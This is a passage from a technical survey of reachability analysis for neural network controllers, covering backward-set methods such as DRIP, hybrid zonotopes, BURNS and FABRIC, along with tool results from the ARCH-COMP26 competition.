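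Backward analysis of a nonlinear version of the robot revealed an unintended fault in its controller, which outputs a speed and a heading between 0 and 2π. The analysis encodes the network exactly in a MILP, so the overapproximation comes only from the plant's equations and the boxes. The backward boxes did not intersect the starting states, which verified safety for nine steps, but they spread to the right of the obstacle, where the robot should be driving away. Just above the horizontal axis the correct heading is close to 0, and just below it is close to 2π, both of which point right. The network is continuous, so somewhere in between it must output π, which points left, into the obstacle. Simulations confirmed that states near the axis lead to a collision. With headings between −π and π instead, the fault would be on the left, and the backward sets would reach the starting states.

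### DRIP: relaxing the network again over the last result

The first box in these methods allows any control within the limits, so it can be much larger than the true backward set, which loosens the relaxation. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) relaxes the loop again over the outer bound it has just computed, and repeats. Each relaxation is valid because the previous bound contains the true set, and each new bound also contains the true set and lies within the previous one.

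In the braking example, the first relaxation over [−1, 1.5] gives the bound [0, 0.667]. Over this smaller interval, the ReLU input is always negative and the control is exactly 0. The second round therefore gives [0, 0.5], which is the true set.

DRIP also replaces the boxes with polytopes. For each face of the target, it computes a linear function of the current state that is never larger than the next state's coordinate in the direction of that face. For any state that enters the target, this function must be at most the face's limit. This condition adds a face to the new bound without a linear program. In the example, the face x ≤ 0.5 of the obstacle gives the condition 0.9x − 0.1 ≤ 0.5.

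DRIP can also run the relaxation directly over a polytope, which earlier methods had to enclose in a box first. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so DRIP adds a linear layer before the loop to turn these weights into states. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the smallest value of a linear function of the weights is its smallest coefficient.

On the double integrator, repeating the relaxation with boxes helped for only five rounds. With polytopes, five rounds gave nearly perfect bounds on the first three backward sets, and relaxing over the polytopes tightened the last two. The final error was 371 times smaller than that of BReach-LP, the looser of the two algorithms from the first paper, for a similar running time of about 0.3 seconds. Everett and colleagues measure the extra area relative to the true set instead of a box around it, so their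 errors are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

For the linear robot, DRIP split the obstacle into four cells and ran 15 rounds, after which the outer bound on the states that enter the obstacle in one step lay entirely inside the obstacle. This one-step bound proves that a robot starting anywhere outside the obstacle will not be inside it at any later sampling time. Between sampling times the robot moves up to 1 unit in each direction, and the model doesn't rule out clipping a corner.

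The polytopes can become complicated because the faces of one step's bound become the target's faces for the preceding time step. In the worst case, the number of faces grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of corners grows even faster in higher dimensions. Enclosing the polytope in a box at each step would prevent this, but Everett and colleagues didn't need to in their experiments. The version they tested requires a linear plant; later work extends the loop to nonlinear plants and to inner bounds.

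### Exact sets with hybrid zonotopes

The methods so far enclose the network between linear functions. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) instead represents the network exactly by its graph, the set of all pairs (x, u) in which u is the network's output for the state x.

The vectors that make up an ordinary zonotope, called generators, have multipliers between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose multipliers must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that the multipliers must satisfy:

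Z = { c + Gξ + Hs : −1 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1, sⱼ = −1 or 1, Aξ + Bs = d }.

Each choice of the binary multipliers s gives a polytope, possibly empty, and the hybrid zonotope is the union of these polytopes. With n binary multipliers, there can be up to 2ⁿ nonempty polytopes. The set can therefore have holes or separate pieces, which no zonotope can have.

For a ReLU unit with input z between −a and b and output y, Zhang and colleagues use one binary multiplier s and four continuous ones:

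z = (b/2)(1 − ξ₂) − (a/2)(ξ₁ + s), y = (b/2)(1 − ξ₂),

with ξ₁ + ξ₃ + s = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − s = 1.

If s = 1, the second equation forces ξ₂ = 1, so y is 0, while ξ₁ is free and z runs from −a to 0. If s = −1, the first equation forces ξ₁ = 1, so z = y, and both run from 0 to b. Together, these two line segments are exactly the graph of the ReLU function.

Hybrid zonotopes remain hybrid zonotopes under linear maps and intersections, so an algorithm can build the graph of the whole network layer by layer. The one-step backward set consists of the states x for which the graph contains a pair (x, u) that the plant maps into the target. If the plant is linear, the next state is a linear function of (x, u), so the algorithm can compute this set without inverting anything. The set is also a hybrid zonotope and becomes the target for the preceding step.

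For the result to be exact, the plant must be linear, known and discrete-time, and the network must use ReLU or other piecewise-linear units. The target and the region of allowed states must be hybrid zonotopes, and the range −a to b must cover every input that a unit can receive. The control input can have limits, since two more ReLU layers reproduce them.

Each unit adds one binary multiplier per step, so the number of multipliers grows linearly with the network's size and with the number of steps. An earlier construction by two of the same researchers grew exponentially with the number of units. In the paper's double-integrator example, the controller has 15 hidden units, and the control limits add 2 more. If the region of allowed states and the target need no binary multipliers, five steps require 5 × 17 = 85, the number the paper reports. The description is compact, but a MILP solver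 has to search among 2⁸⁵ (about 4 × 10²⁵) combinations of multiplier values to determine whether the backward set contains a starting state.

In this example, constructing the exact sets for all five steps took 0.05 seconds, and the search then took 0.64 seconds. BReach-LP took 1.23 seconds and ReBReach-LP took 11.7, although these run in a different programming language. The exact sets did not overlap the starting states, which verified the controller. The boxes from both linear-programming methods did overlap them, which Zhang and colleagues describe as "false unsafe detection". The overlap alone leaves the property undecided, but the exact sets show that it occurred only because the boxes were too large. In a second example, a robot with four state variables, the exact set needed 95 binary multipliers after five steps, and the search took 0.75 seconds.

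An exact backward set contains every state that leads into the obstacle and no others. If the solver finishes, its result therefore shows whether any starting state leads into the obstacle, up to rounding tolerances. If one does, the solution includes an example. When the search is too slow, the binary multipliers can take any value between −1 and 1 instead, which turns the problem into a linear program and the set into an outer bound.

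### When the plant is curved

A hybrid zonotope is a union of polytopes with flat faces, so it cannot match the graph of a curved function exactly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu's 2024 follow-up, *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore computes outer bounds for nonlinear plants. It encloses the plant's equation between piecewise-linear functions and combines this enclosure with the exact graph of the ReLU network, so only the plant adds slack. It encloses tanh and sigmoid units in the same way, so networks that use them add slack too.

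The method is tested on a Duffing oscillator, whose only nonlinear term is the cube of x₁. The method encloses this term using ten breakpoints over the range of x₁, from −2 to 1.1. If the breakpoints are evenly spaced, each piece is about 0.34 wide, and near −2 a straight line between two breakpoints differs from the cube by up to about 0.16. This error shrinks with the square of the piece width, so halving the range of x₁ with the same number of breakpoints would reduce it to about a quarter.

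The algorithm uses this fact much as DRIP does. It computes the backward sets, finds the range of the variables within them, and encloses the plant again over that smaller range. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with a grid of simulated states and found that one round removed nearly all the error that repetition could remove. Further rounds took more time and did not reduce the error.

### How far exact methods reach in 2025 and 2026

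The exact examples from 2023 are small, with 15 hidden units and five steps. The 2023 construction adds one binary multiplier per hidden unit at each step, so the Cartpole controller that PREMAP handles, with 128 hidden units, would add 640 over five steps even if its plant were linear. Many of these may be unnecessary, because stable units, whose input cannot change sign, need no binary multiplier.

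In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use binary multipliers only for unstable units and let the user cap the number of multipliers. They rank unstable units by the area of the triangle between the ReLU and its linear relaxation. A unit with an input between −1 and 1 has an area of 0.5, so it takes priority over a unit with an input between −0.1 and 1, which has an area of 0.05. Units beyond the cap get the relaxation, and the result is an outer bound.

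Zhang and Xu apply this to recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. They compute the set of all pairs of a first state and the state t steps later. Restricting the first state to the starting set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the later state to a target gives the backward one. Their controller and plant model are both recurrent ReLU networks, so the sets are exact for the learned model but don't account for differences between it and the physical plant. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses hybrid zonotopes during training.

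With a low cap, an overlap between the backward bound and the starting states leaves the property undecided. Raising the cap can remove the overlap, which would show that the relaxed units caused it. If the overlap remains when every unstable unit has its binary multiplier, the model reaches the obstacle.

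## TORA, a unicycle and an aircraft: states guaranteed to reach the goal

The designer of an autopilot may want to know from which attitudes the autopilot is certain to level the aircraft out. Like the questions about the double integrator and the ground robot, this one runs backwards in time, but the target is now a goal instead of an obstacle. The designer needs an inner bound on the backward set, because an outer bound may include attitudes from which the aircraft never levels out. In *BURNS* (2024, published in conference proceedings in 2026), Sidrane and Tumova describe what they believe is the first method that computes such inner bounds for nonlinear plants with network controllers. They say earlier inner bounds on backward sets covered only linear plants.

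### May and must

Suppose a closed loop takes the state x to x/2 + w, where w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is the interval from 0 to 0.5. From x = 0.6, the next state lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so the loop enters the target whatever the disturbance. From x = 1.1, the next state lies between 0.45 and 0.65, so the loop enters the target only for some disturbances. The states that enter the target in one step for every disturbance form the interval [0.2, 0.8], and those that enter it for at least one form [−0.2, 1.2].

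Akinwande, Katz and colleagues give the general definitions in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. Let next(y, t) be the set of all states that the loop can reach from y in t steps under the allowed disturbances. For a target X,

must(X, t) = { y : next(y, t) ⊆ X }, may(X, t) = { y : next(y, t) ∩ X ≠ ∅ }.

A reach property requires the loop to arrive at the goal under every disturbance, so the starting states have to be in the must set of the goal. An avoid property requires that no disturbance push the loop into the unsafe set, so the starting states have to be outside the may set of the unsafe set. Confusing the may and must sets gives the wrong answer for the state 1.1. If the target is a goal, 1.1 is in the may set, but the loop misses the goal when w = 0. If the target is an obstacle, 1.1 is outside the must set, but the loop hits the obstacle when w = −0.1.

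An analyst who cannot compute the must set of the goal exactly needs an inner bound on it, because every state in that bound reaches the goal. For the may set of the unsafe set, the analyst needs an outer bound, because every state outside it is safe. The January 2026 version of the FABRIC paper, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, defined only the must set and used it for both properties. With disturbances, that definition would treat starting states such as 1.1 as safe, even though some disturbances send them into the obstacle.

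The distinction also matters without disturbances, because the enclosure of a nonlinear plant allows several next states where the real loop has one, just as the relaxed network allowed several controls in the braking example. The must set of the enclosure is therefore an inner bound on the true backward set, and this bound shrinks as the enclosure gets looser.

### BURNS: the distance to the nearest escape

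BURNS, the method of Sidrane and Tumova, borrows an idea from research on image classifiers, where a verifier finds the smallest change to a picture that could alter its label. Any smaller change leaves the label the same. Similarly, BURNS takes a state from which the loop reaches the goal and finds the nearest state from which it might not.

The algorithm first encloses the plant's dynamics. As summarised in *TTT* (2024), which presents a related method for forward analysis, it rewrites the equations as many functions of one variable, bounds each one between piecewise-linear functions, and turns the bounds into constraints of a MILP, which also encodes the ReLU network exactly.

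Next, BURNS draws points from a chosen region of the state space and simulates the loop from each one, until it finds a point c that ends in the goal. With c as the centre, it solves the MILP

minimise ε subject to ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, and some path of the enclosure from x ends outside the interior of the goal.

If distance is measured as the largest difference in any single variable, the states within ε of c form a box. Every state strictly inside the box reaches the goal, so the whole box belongs to the backward set. BURNS repeats this for several centres and takes the union of the boxes. For each further step back in time, the MILP contains one more copy of the plant and the network.

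As an example, suppose the closed loop maps x to x² and the goal is the interval from 0.25 to 1. Among positive states, the true backward set is [0.5, 1]. If the enclosure contains every next state within 0.05 of x², it extends outside the goal for states below √0.3 ≈ 0.548 or above √0.95 ≈ 0.975. The nearest such escape from a centre at 0.8 is at 0.975, which gives the box [0.625, 0.975]. A centre at 0.6 gives [0.548, 0.652]. Together, the boxes cover 85% of the true set, and adding more centres cannot increase this. The state 0.52 does reach the goal, but its enclosure extends down to 0.22, so a box centred there has no width.

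Sidrane and Tumova prove that the boxes are sound, assuming the solver finds the true minimum. Suppose the solver finds the escape at 0.548 but runs out of time before it finds the one at 0.975. A box that reaches as far as the known escape would be [0.548, 1.052], and it would contain 1.04, which the loop sends to 1.08, outside the goal. To stay sound when the solver stops early, the algorithm has to use the lower bound on ε that the solver has proved so far.

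Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on the nonlinear ground robot, which moves at a constant speed in a direction that the network chooses. The network has three layers of ten ReLU units, and the goal is a 2 × 1 rectangle. The table gives their estimate, from random simulation, of the share of the true backward set that the boxes cover.

| Steps before the goal | 5 centres per step | 15 centres per step | 25 centres per step |
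|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 85% | 96% |
| 2 | 15% | 89% | 93% |
| 3 | 67% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 23% | 75% | 81% |
| 5 | 32% | 84% | 85% |
| 6 | 28% | 68% | 80% |
| 7 | 34% | 64% | 80% |
| All steps together | 59% | 88% | 94% |

Sidrane and Tumova attribute the decline in coverage over the steps to enclosure errors, which probably accumulate. At step 7, going from 15 to 25 centres raises the coverage from 64% to 80% with the same enclosure, so having too few boxes also caused at least 16 of the 36 missing percentage points. The runs took 3.1, 8.5 and 13.2 minutes, and the seventh step used more than half of the time.

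They then checked two sets of starting states. A set passes if every state in it lies in some box of some step, so different states may arrive at different times. FABRIC's stricter definition requires the whole starting set to lie in the must set at a single time. The first set passed with 15 and with 25 centres. The second never passed, which leaves the property undecided, although a figure caption describes the set as unsafe. Even with 25 centres the boxes miss about 6% of the true set, and the second starting set could lie partly in the missed part. One simulation that starts in the second set and misses the goal would settle the question.

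### FABRIC: an outer set, then candidates inside it

BURNS looks for good states in a large region that the user has to choose. Akinwande and colleagues first compute an outer box and then search inside it.

Their outer algorithm, DRiPy, extends the repeated relaxation of DRIP to nonlinear plants. It encloses the plant's equation over the whole operating domain and encodes the network in a MILP. For each state variable, it finds the smallest and largest values from which some path of the enclosure enters the target. These values define a box that becomes the new domain. The algorithm stops when a round shrinks the box's volume by less than 1%, or after ten rounds.

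The experiments use three systems. TORA is the cart on a spring from the RINO tests, here in discrete time. The unicycle is a simple car described by two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. The aircraft has three variables for its orientation and three for its rotation rates. Akinwande and colleagues trained a small, a medium and a large controller for each system and compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, the method for nonlinear plants by Rober and colleagues. For the medium controllers, the table gives the volume of the outer box after five backward steps and the computing time.

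| System | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one round | DRiPy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.157 (2.6 s) | 0.0411 (5.2 s) |
| Unicycle | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Aircraft | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

On TORA, HyBReach-MILP is faster and slightly tighter than a single round of DRiPy because it represents the plant more precisely. On the unicycle and the aircraft, that precision takes too much computation. The solver often ran out of time, in which case the volumes reflect the bounds it had proved by then. The aircraft's operating domain has a volume of about 593,000, so HyBReach-MILP excluded only about a third of it. The running time of repeated DRiPy varies a good deal with the controller. On the unicycle, it took 1,898 seconds with the small controller and 1,611 with the large one.

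For the inner set, Akinwande and colleagues look for the largest box that lies within the outer box and whose outer forward image stays in the target. They propose three ways to find one.

SHARP keeps the centre of the outer box and shrinks its sides until the forward test succeeds. A line search chooses the next size to try, and each trial needs a forward analysis.

CRISP samples points in the outer box and labels each one positive if its forward image lies in the target. It then takes the largest box that fits inside the convex hull of the positive points (the smallest convex set containing them). This needs far fewer forward analyses of whole boxes, and the resulting box does not have to share its centre with the outer one.

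CLEAN uses the negative points instead and finds the largest box in the outer set that contains none of them. Each negative point must lie outside the box in at least one variable, and choosing which one requires binary variables, so the problem is a MILP.

CRISP and CLEAN only produce candidates, since they can miss bad states between the samples. The algorithm runs an outer forward analysis of the whole candidate and accepts it only if the result lies in the target. Otherwise, it searches again within the rejected candidate, and it returns the empty set after ten failed rounds.

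The squaring example shows how the three methods can differ. If negative states are allowed, the backward set of [0.25, 1] is two pieces, [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], and the outer box is [−1, 1]. SHARP fails because every box around the centre contains 0, from which the loop never reaches the goal. The hull of CRISP's positive samples spans the gap between the pieces, so its first candidate is almost the whole outer box, and the forward test rejects it. CLEAN finds a box close to one of the pieces, but the box may extend slightly past the piece's inner edge, up to the nearest negative sample, and the forward test would then reject it.

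### The inner set inherits the slack of the forward analysis

An outer forward image that is too large can reject a candidate that truly lies in the backward set. In the squaring example, take the candidate [a, 1]. A simple enclosure bounds x² from above by the straight line through its two end values and from below by the tangent at the midpoint. The upper line gives a largest next state of 1, which is exact. The tangent gives a smallest next state of

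a² − (1 − a)²/4,

where the true value is a². For a = 0.5 this is 0.1875, below the limit of 0.25, so the algorithm rejects [0.5, 1], although the loop takes every state in it to the goal. The algorithm can accept only candidates with a of at least 0.549. With two tangents, one for each half of the candidate, the error at the left end falls to (1 − a)²/16, and the largest acceptable candidate grows to [0.515, 1].

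Both cases have the same loop and the same true backward set, and differ only in the forward analysis. A small or empty inner set can therefore come from a controller that rarely reaches the goal, a loose forward analysis, or a poor search for candidates. In the example, the coarser enclosure loses 10% of the positive piece and the finer one loses 3%. The loss can grow over several steps, because each accepted box becomes the target for the preceding step, and a smaller target admits fewer candidates. Akinwande and colleagues reduce this loss by checking several steps together in one MILP, which takes more time.

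The table gives the volumes of the inner sets after five backward steps. A dash marks BURNS runs that ended without a set of positive volume, and "failed" marks runs that stopped early for another reason.

| System and controller | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 6.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.85 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.82 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.41 × 10⁻⁶ |
| TORA, medium | 6.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.85 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.82 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
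| TORA, large | 4.70 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.84 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle, small | – | 0.0059 | 0.0194 | 0.0167 |
| Unicycle, medium | – | 0.0059 | 0.0343 | 0.0147 |
| Unicycle, large | – | 0.0059 | 0.0086 | 0.0161 |
| Aircraft, small | – | 1.31 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.86 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.05 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Aircraft, medium | failed | 1.31 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.68 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.47 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Aircraft, large | failed | 1.31 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.83 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.05 × 10⁻⁴ |

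On TORA, BURNS finds the largest sets, 1.2 to 1.7 times the volume of CRISP's, but takes 33 to 66 seconds where CRISP takes 9 to 14. BURNS has the same volume and the same time, to a hundredth of a second, for the small and medium controllers, so one of those rows may be a copying error. On the unicycle and the aircraft, CRISP always returns a set and BURNS never does. CRISP takes about two minutes on the unicycle with the small and medium controllers, three with the large one, and about an hour and a half on the aircraft.

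Akinwande and colleagues attribute the failure on the aircraft to the search for centres. BURNS samples the whole six-dimensional domain, and memory limited it to 50 million samples. A backward set with a volume of 0.01 would fill about one part in 59 million of that domain, so the search could easily miss it. For the unicycle, they report only that BURNS finished without a usable set. With the small controller, it stopped after 606 seconds, just past the 600-second limit for one solver call, so perhaps the solver had not yet proved any positive distance to the nearest escape.

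These failures come from a reimplementation that Akinwande and colleagues wrote from the description in the BURNS paper. They also report the best of ten attempts, which suggests that they compared single boxes, whereas Sidrane and Tumova combine 15 or 25 boxes. The comparison is good evidence that sampling the whole domain scales badly, but weaker evidence about how much a tuned version of BURNS would cover on TORA or the unicycle.

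The two groups also disagree about what the BURNS sets prove. Akinwande and colleagues call them "not certified" and say their soundness is only assumed by construction, whereas SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN return a set only after it passes a forward test. Sidrane and Tumova, however, prove that the construction is sound. If the encoding is correct and the radius comes from the solver's proved lower limit, the MILP already rules out an escape from the box, and a forward test would protect only against mistakes in the code. Akinwande and colleagues state that all their reported results use such proved limits. If that includes the BURNS runs, the TORA boxes should be valid too.

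### Two volumes for two different targets

For the medium TORA controller, the outer box has a volume of 0.0411 and the inner box from CRISP has a volume of 0.000382, about 108 times smaller. For the medium aircraft controller, the ratio is almost 190,000. The two volumes in each ratio appear to belong to different targets, which would mean the ratios don't measure the gap between inner and outer bounds on the same set. Akinwande and colleagues ran the backward analyses with "the corresponding avoid and goal sets", and their definitions pair outer sets with the avoid set and inner sets with the goal set. The appendix lists quite different avoid and goal sets.

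| System | Volume of the goal set | Volume of the avoid set |
|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.16 | 0.0256 |
| Unicycle | 1 | about 4 |
| Aircraft | 1 | 0.00043 |

The TORA figures support this reading. When a controller draws states together, the backward set is larger than its target, so an outer bound for the goal should normally exceed the goal's volume of 0.16. The reported bound, 0.0411, is far below that but above the volume of the avoid set.

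In all three systems, the goal and the avoid set share no states. A state guaranteed to be in the goal after five steps cannot be in the avoid set then, so the true backward sets do not overlap either. The inner box therefore does not lie inside the set that the outer box encloses, and the ratio of the boxes' volumes does not measure how loose either bound is.

Measuring the gap between the inner and outer bounds requires computing both for the same target. The experiments could do this, since DRiPy already computes an outer box for the goal before searching for an inner one. Simulation could then show how much of the gap comes from the outer bound being too large and how much from the inner bound being too small. The aircraft has no disturbance, and the unicycle's disturbance changes the speed by at most 0.00002 per step, so in nearly every case one simulated run is enough to tell whether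 a state reaches the goal. The results therefore hardly test how well the methods handle disturbances.

### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC combines the backward sets with a forward analysis by splitting a run of T steps into F forward steps from the starting set and B backward steps from the target. For a reach property, the outer forward set after F steps must lie inside the inner backward set of the goal. For an avoid property, the forward sets must miss the avoid set at every step up to F, and the last one must also miss the outer backward sets of the avoid set. If either test fails, the property remains undecided, because the failure could come from looseness in the forward or the backward approximation.

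On TORA, FABRIC's combination of 15 forward and 5 backward steps is slower than forward analysis alone. Forward analysis checks both properties in 2 to 3.3 seconds, while FABRIC takes 10 to 17 seconds for the reach property and another 6 to 9 for the avoid property. On the unicycle, with 47 forward and 3 backward steps, FABRIC is faster. With the small controller, forward analysis takes 1,303 seconds, while FABRIC takes 281 for the reach property and 292 for the avoid property. Across the three controllers, FABRIC is 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast, even when its times for the two properties are added together. The saving is surprisingly large given that FABRIC replaces only 3 of 50 forward steps with backward ones, and the way the remaining forward steps are grouped may contribute to it.

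On the aircraft, with 8 forward and 2 backward steps, FABRIC checks the avoid property about 1.7 times as fast as forward analysis alone. It is slower on the reach property because it has to test the inner candidates repeatedly with forward analysis. Checking both properties takes FABRIC about twice as long as forward analysis alone.

In the appendix, the unicycle's starting speeds lie between 1.5 and 1.51, but its operating domain allows only speeds from −1 to 1. This is probably a misprint. If the backward analysis did use that domain, its outer sets would leave out every faster state, so avoiding those sets would not prove that a faster unicycle is safe.

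### Both bounds for the same target

In *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, Zhang, Winn and colleagues compute both an outer and an inner backward set for one goal. Their plant receives a correction u in addition to the network's output, and a state belongs to the backward set if some sequence of corrections takes it to the goal. Suitable corrections therefore exist for every state in the inner set, but the network may not reach the goal without them.

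The method represents the network's graph exactly as a union of constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose multipliers must also satisfy linear equations. Each constrained zonotope corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive units. To get the inner set, the method replaces the plant's equation with a linear one and bounds the error. It then shrinks the goal by that bound and computes the exact backward set of the shrunken goal for the linear plant. Any state in this backward set reaches the original goal for every error within the bound.

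The example is a car that moves 0.1 per step, with a goal 0.1 wide in each coordinate. The linearisation error in a coordinate is at most 0.05 times the square of the change in heading, in radians, from the point of linearisation. If the headings vary by 0.3 either way, the error is at most 0.0045 on each side, so the goal narrows from 0.1 to 0.091. If they vary by 1, the bound is 0.05 and the goal shrinks to a point. The range of headings comes from the outer backward set, so a looser outer set gives a smaller inner set. In simulations over three steps, every sampled trajectory reached the goal. In a run of ten steps, the car missed the goal without the corrections and reached it with them.

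*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes both bounds in a single run for a fixed network. It applies only to networks whose units use Bernstein polynomials, which are easy to bound because their values always lie between their smallest and largest coefficients. Like PREMAP, BernBRS places linear upper and lower bounds on each quantity that the target limits, and splits the input region where splitting should narrow the bounds most. But it takes both the inner and the outer set from the same pair of linear functions.

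One test case is a closed loop for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Albool and Shoukry linearise the robot's dynamics and merge them with its controller into one network. The two bounds are proved for that merged network. Its agreement with the original simulator is tested by experiment rather than proved, so a state in the inner set could still miss the target in the simulator.

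## Competition benchmarks: violated, verified or undecided

When one tool leaves a property undecided, another may settle it. The yearly ARCH competition allows such comparisons by having several verification tools analyse the same controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of the competition's category for neural network controllers. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) tackled twelve benchmarks on the same server. The organisers do not rank the tools, and each team chose its own settings.

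A tool can verify a benchmark, refute it or leave it undecided, which the competition calls verified, falsified and unknown. The tools verify with outer bounds but refute with single trajectories instead of inner bounds. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the property, CORA encloses that run in a guaranteed outer bound. JuliaReach picks a starting state and encloses its trajectory in the same way, while CROWN-Reach relies on sampled simulations.

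The table gives the verdicts of three tools on some of the benchmarks, with times in seconds. A dash means that the tool reported no result. The fourth tool, immrax, analyses a slightly different closed loop.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | refuted (5.6) | refuted (1.2) | refuted (0.4) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | undecided (5.6) | verified (67) | verified (825) |
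| Single pendulum | verified (4.1) | verified (0.6) | verified (4.1) |
| Navigation, standard controller | verified (412) | verified (135) | undecided |
| Navigation, robust controller | verified (2.3) | verified (22) | verified (7.6) |
| Quadrotor | verified (33) | verified (3,466) | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided (95) | – | undecided |

### The double pendulum

The double pendulum has two rods joined end to end, with a mass at the end of each. A network sets two torques to keep the rods upright. The state is the two angles from the vertical, in radians, and the two angular velocities. All four variables start between 1 and 1.3.

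The competition uses two controllers with different requirements. With the "more robust" controller, all four variables must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. With the "less robust" one, they must stay between −1.7 and 2 for a full second. Because the "more robust" controller has narrower limits, violating its requirement does not show that it is the worse of the two.

CROWN-Reach refutes the property of the "more robust" controller with a simulation from (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3), the upper corner of the starting set. JuliaReach starts from the same corner and finds the violation within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds. From this corner, a rod that slowed down at a constant rate would have to decelerate at no less than 4.2 rad/s² to stay below the angle limit of 1.5, and at no more than 7 rad/s² to avoid swinging back faster than −1.5 before the end. CORA and JuliaReach both plot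 the violating run in terms of the angular velocities, so the controller probably brakes too hard.

For the "less robust" controller, CORA returned no verdict after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 225 boxes and verified all of them in 67 seconds, and JuliaReach did the same with 72 boxes in 14 minutes. If either proof is correct, the controller meets its requirement, so CORA's undecided result comes entirely from its bounds at the settings used. The two proofs also support each other because the tools bound the network differently, CROWN-Reach with linear functions and JuliaReach with zonotopes, although both enclose the plant with Taylor models.

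JuliaReach took about 2,000 times as long for the proof as for the refutation, which needed only one starting state.

### When no change to the controller is needed

In the navigation benchmark, a robot must drive around a square obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. In the 2024 competition report by Manzanas Lopez, CORA left the standard controller undecided after 8 seconds. In 2026, CORA verified the same controller, which had not been retrained, in 412 seconds by repeatedly splitting the starting set.

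The second navigation controller has the same architecture, but its developers trained it on sets of perturbed states instead of single points. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds. Both controllers are safe for this task, but the first took about 180 times as long to verify. A safe controller can therefore contribute to an undecided result, because its response to small changes in the state affects how quickly the bounds loosen.

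The quadrotor's three position and three velocity variables each start within 0.4 of zero, and it must climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. CORA verified this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only with each starting interval 100 times narrower, which makes the starting set's volume 10¹² times smaller, so its result leaves the original property undecided. CORA's result for the cartpole benchmark also leaves the original property undecided, although the competition table marks it as verified. CORA reduced each starting interval to 40% of its width, so its proof covers only 2.6% of the original volume.

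No tool decided the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from another spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The starting set also leaves very little margin. If the spacecraft starts 70 metres away along both axes, its speed can already be 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. An outer bound that overestimates this speed by 2% cannot verify the property. JuliaReach verified it for half the range of starting velocities, where the highest starting speed is 0.198 metres per second. Simulations suggest that the controller also works from the full starting set.

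### When one tool verifies and another refutes

If one sound tool verifies a property, another may leave it undecided but cannot refute it for the same closed loop. The results for the single pendulum seem to break this rule. The pendulum's angle starts between 1 and 1.175 and must lie between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this property, but immrax refuted it in 0.03 seconds.

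The verdicts apply to different closed loops, so they do not contradict each other. In the benchmark, the torque stays fixed for 0.05 seconds at a time, but immrax supports only controllers that update continuously. With continuous control, a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set is still above 1 after half a second.

In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) attribute a disagreement on another benchmark, attitude control, to the same difference. The table in the 2026 report lists this benchmark as refuted by immrax, but according to the accompanying text, immrax verified it, and the report shows no violating trajectory. The table entry is therefore weak evidence of a violation.

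In the aircraft collision benchmark, simplifying the pilot's behavior can hide a violation. The network advises the pilot, who may choose among several accelerations, and the property must hold for every choice. For a starting climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the property when the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, but refuted it when the pilot takes the one that brings the two aircraft closer together. The property is therefore violated for that starting climb rate.

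### Splitting the whole closed loop

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach split the starting set into a grid that their developers chose by hand. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett describe CLIPPER, an algorithm that chooses the splits automatically and can also split the states at later times. It extends branch-and-bound, the standard search method for verifying a network alone, to the closed loop.

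CLIPPER works in discrete time and represents the whole run as one graph. For each time step, the graph contains a copy of the network, nodes for the plant's nonlinear terms, and a linear layer that combines them into the next state. CLIPPER can then propagate linear bounds from the last state back to the first, which preserves correlations between variables and between time steps. In the earlier rotating-square example, linear bounds through all eight steps would be exact. By default, CLIPPER uses boxes because they take less computation, and it uses linear bounds across multiple steps where a check fails.

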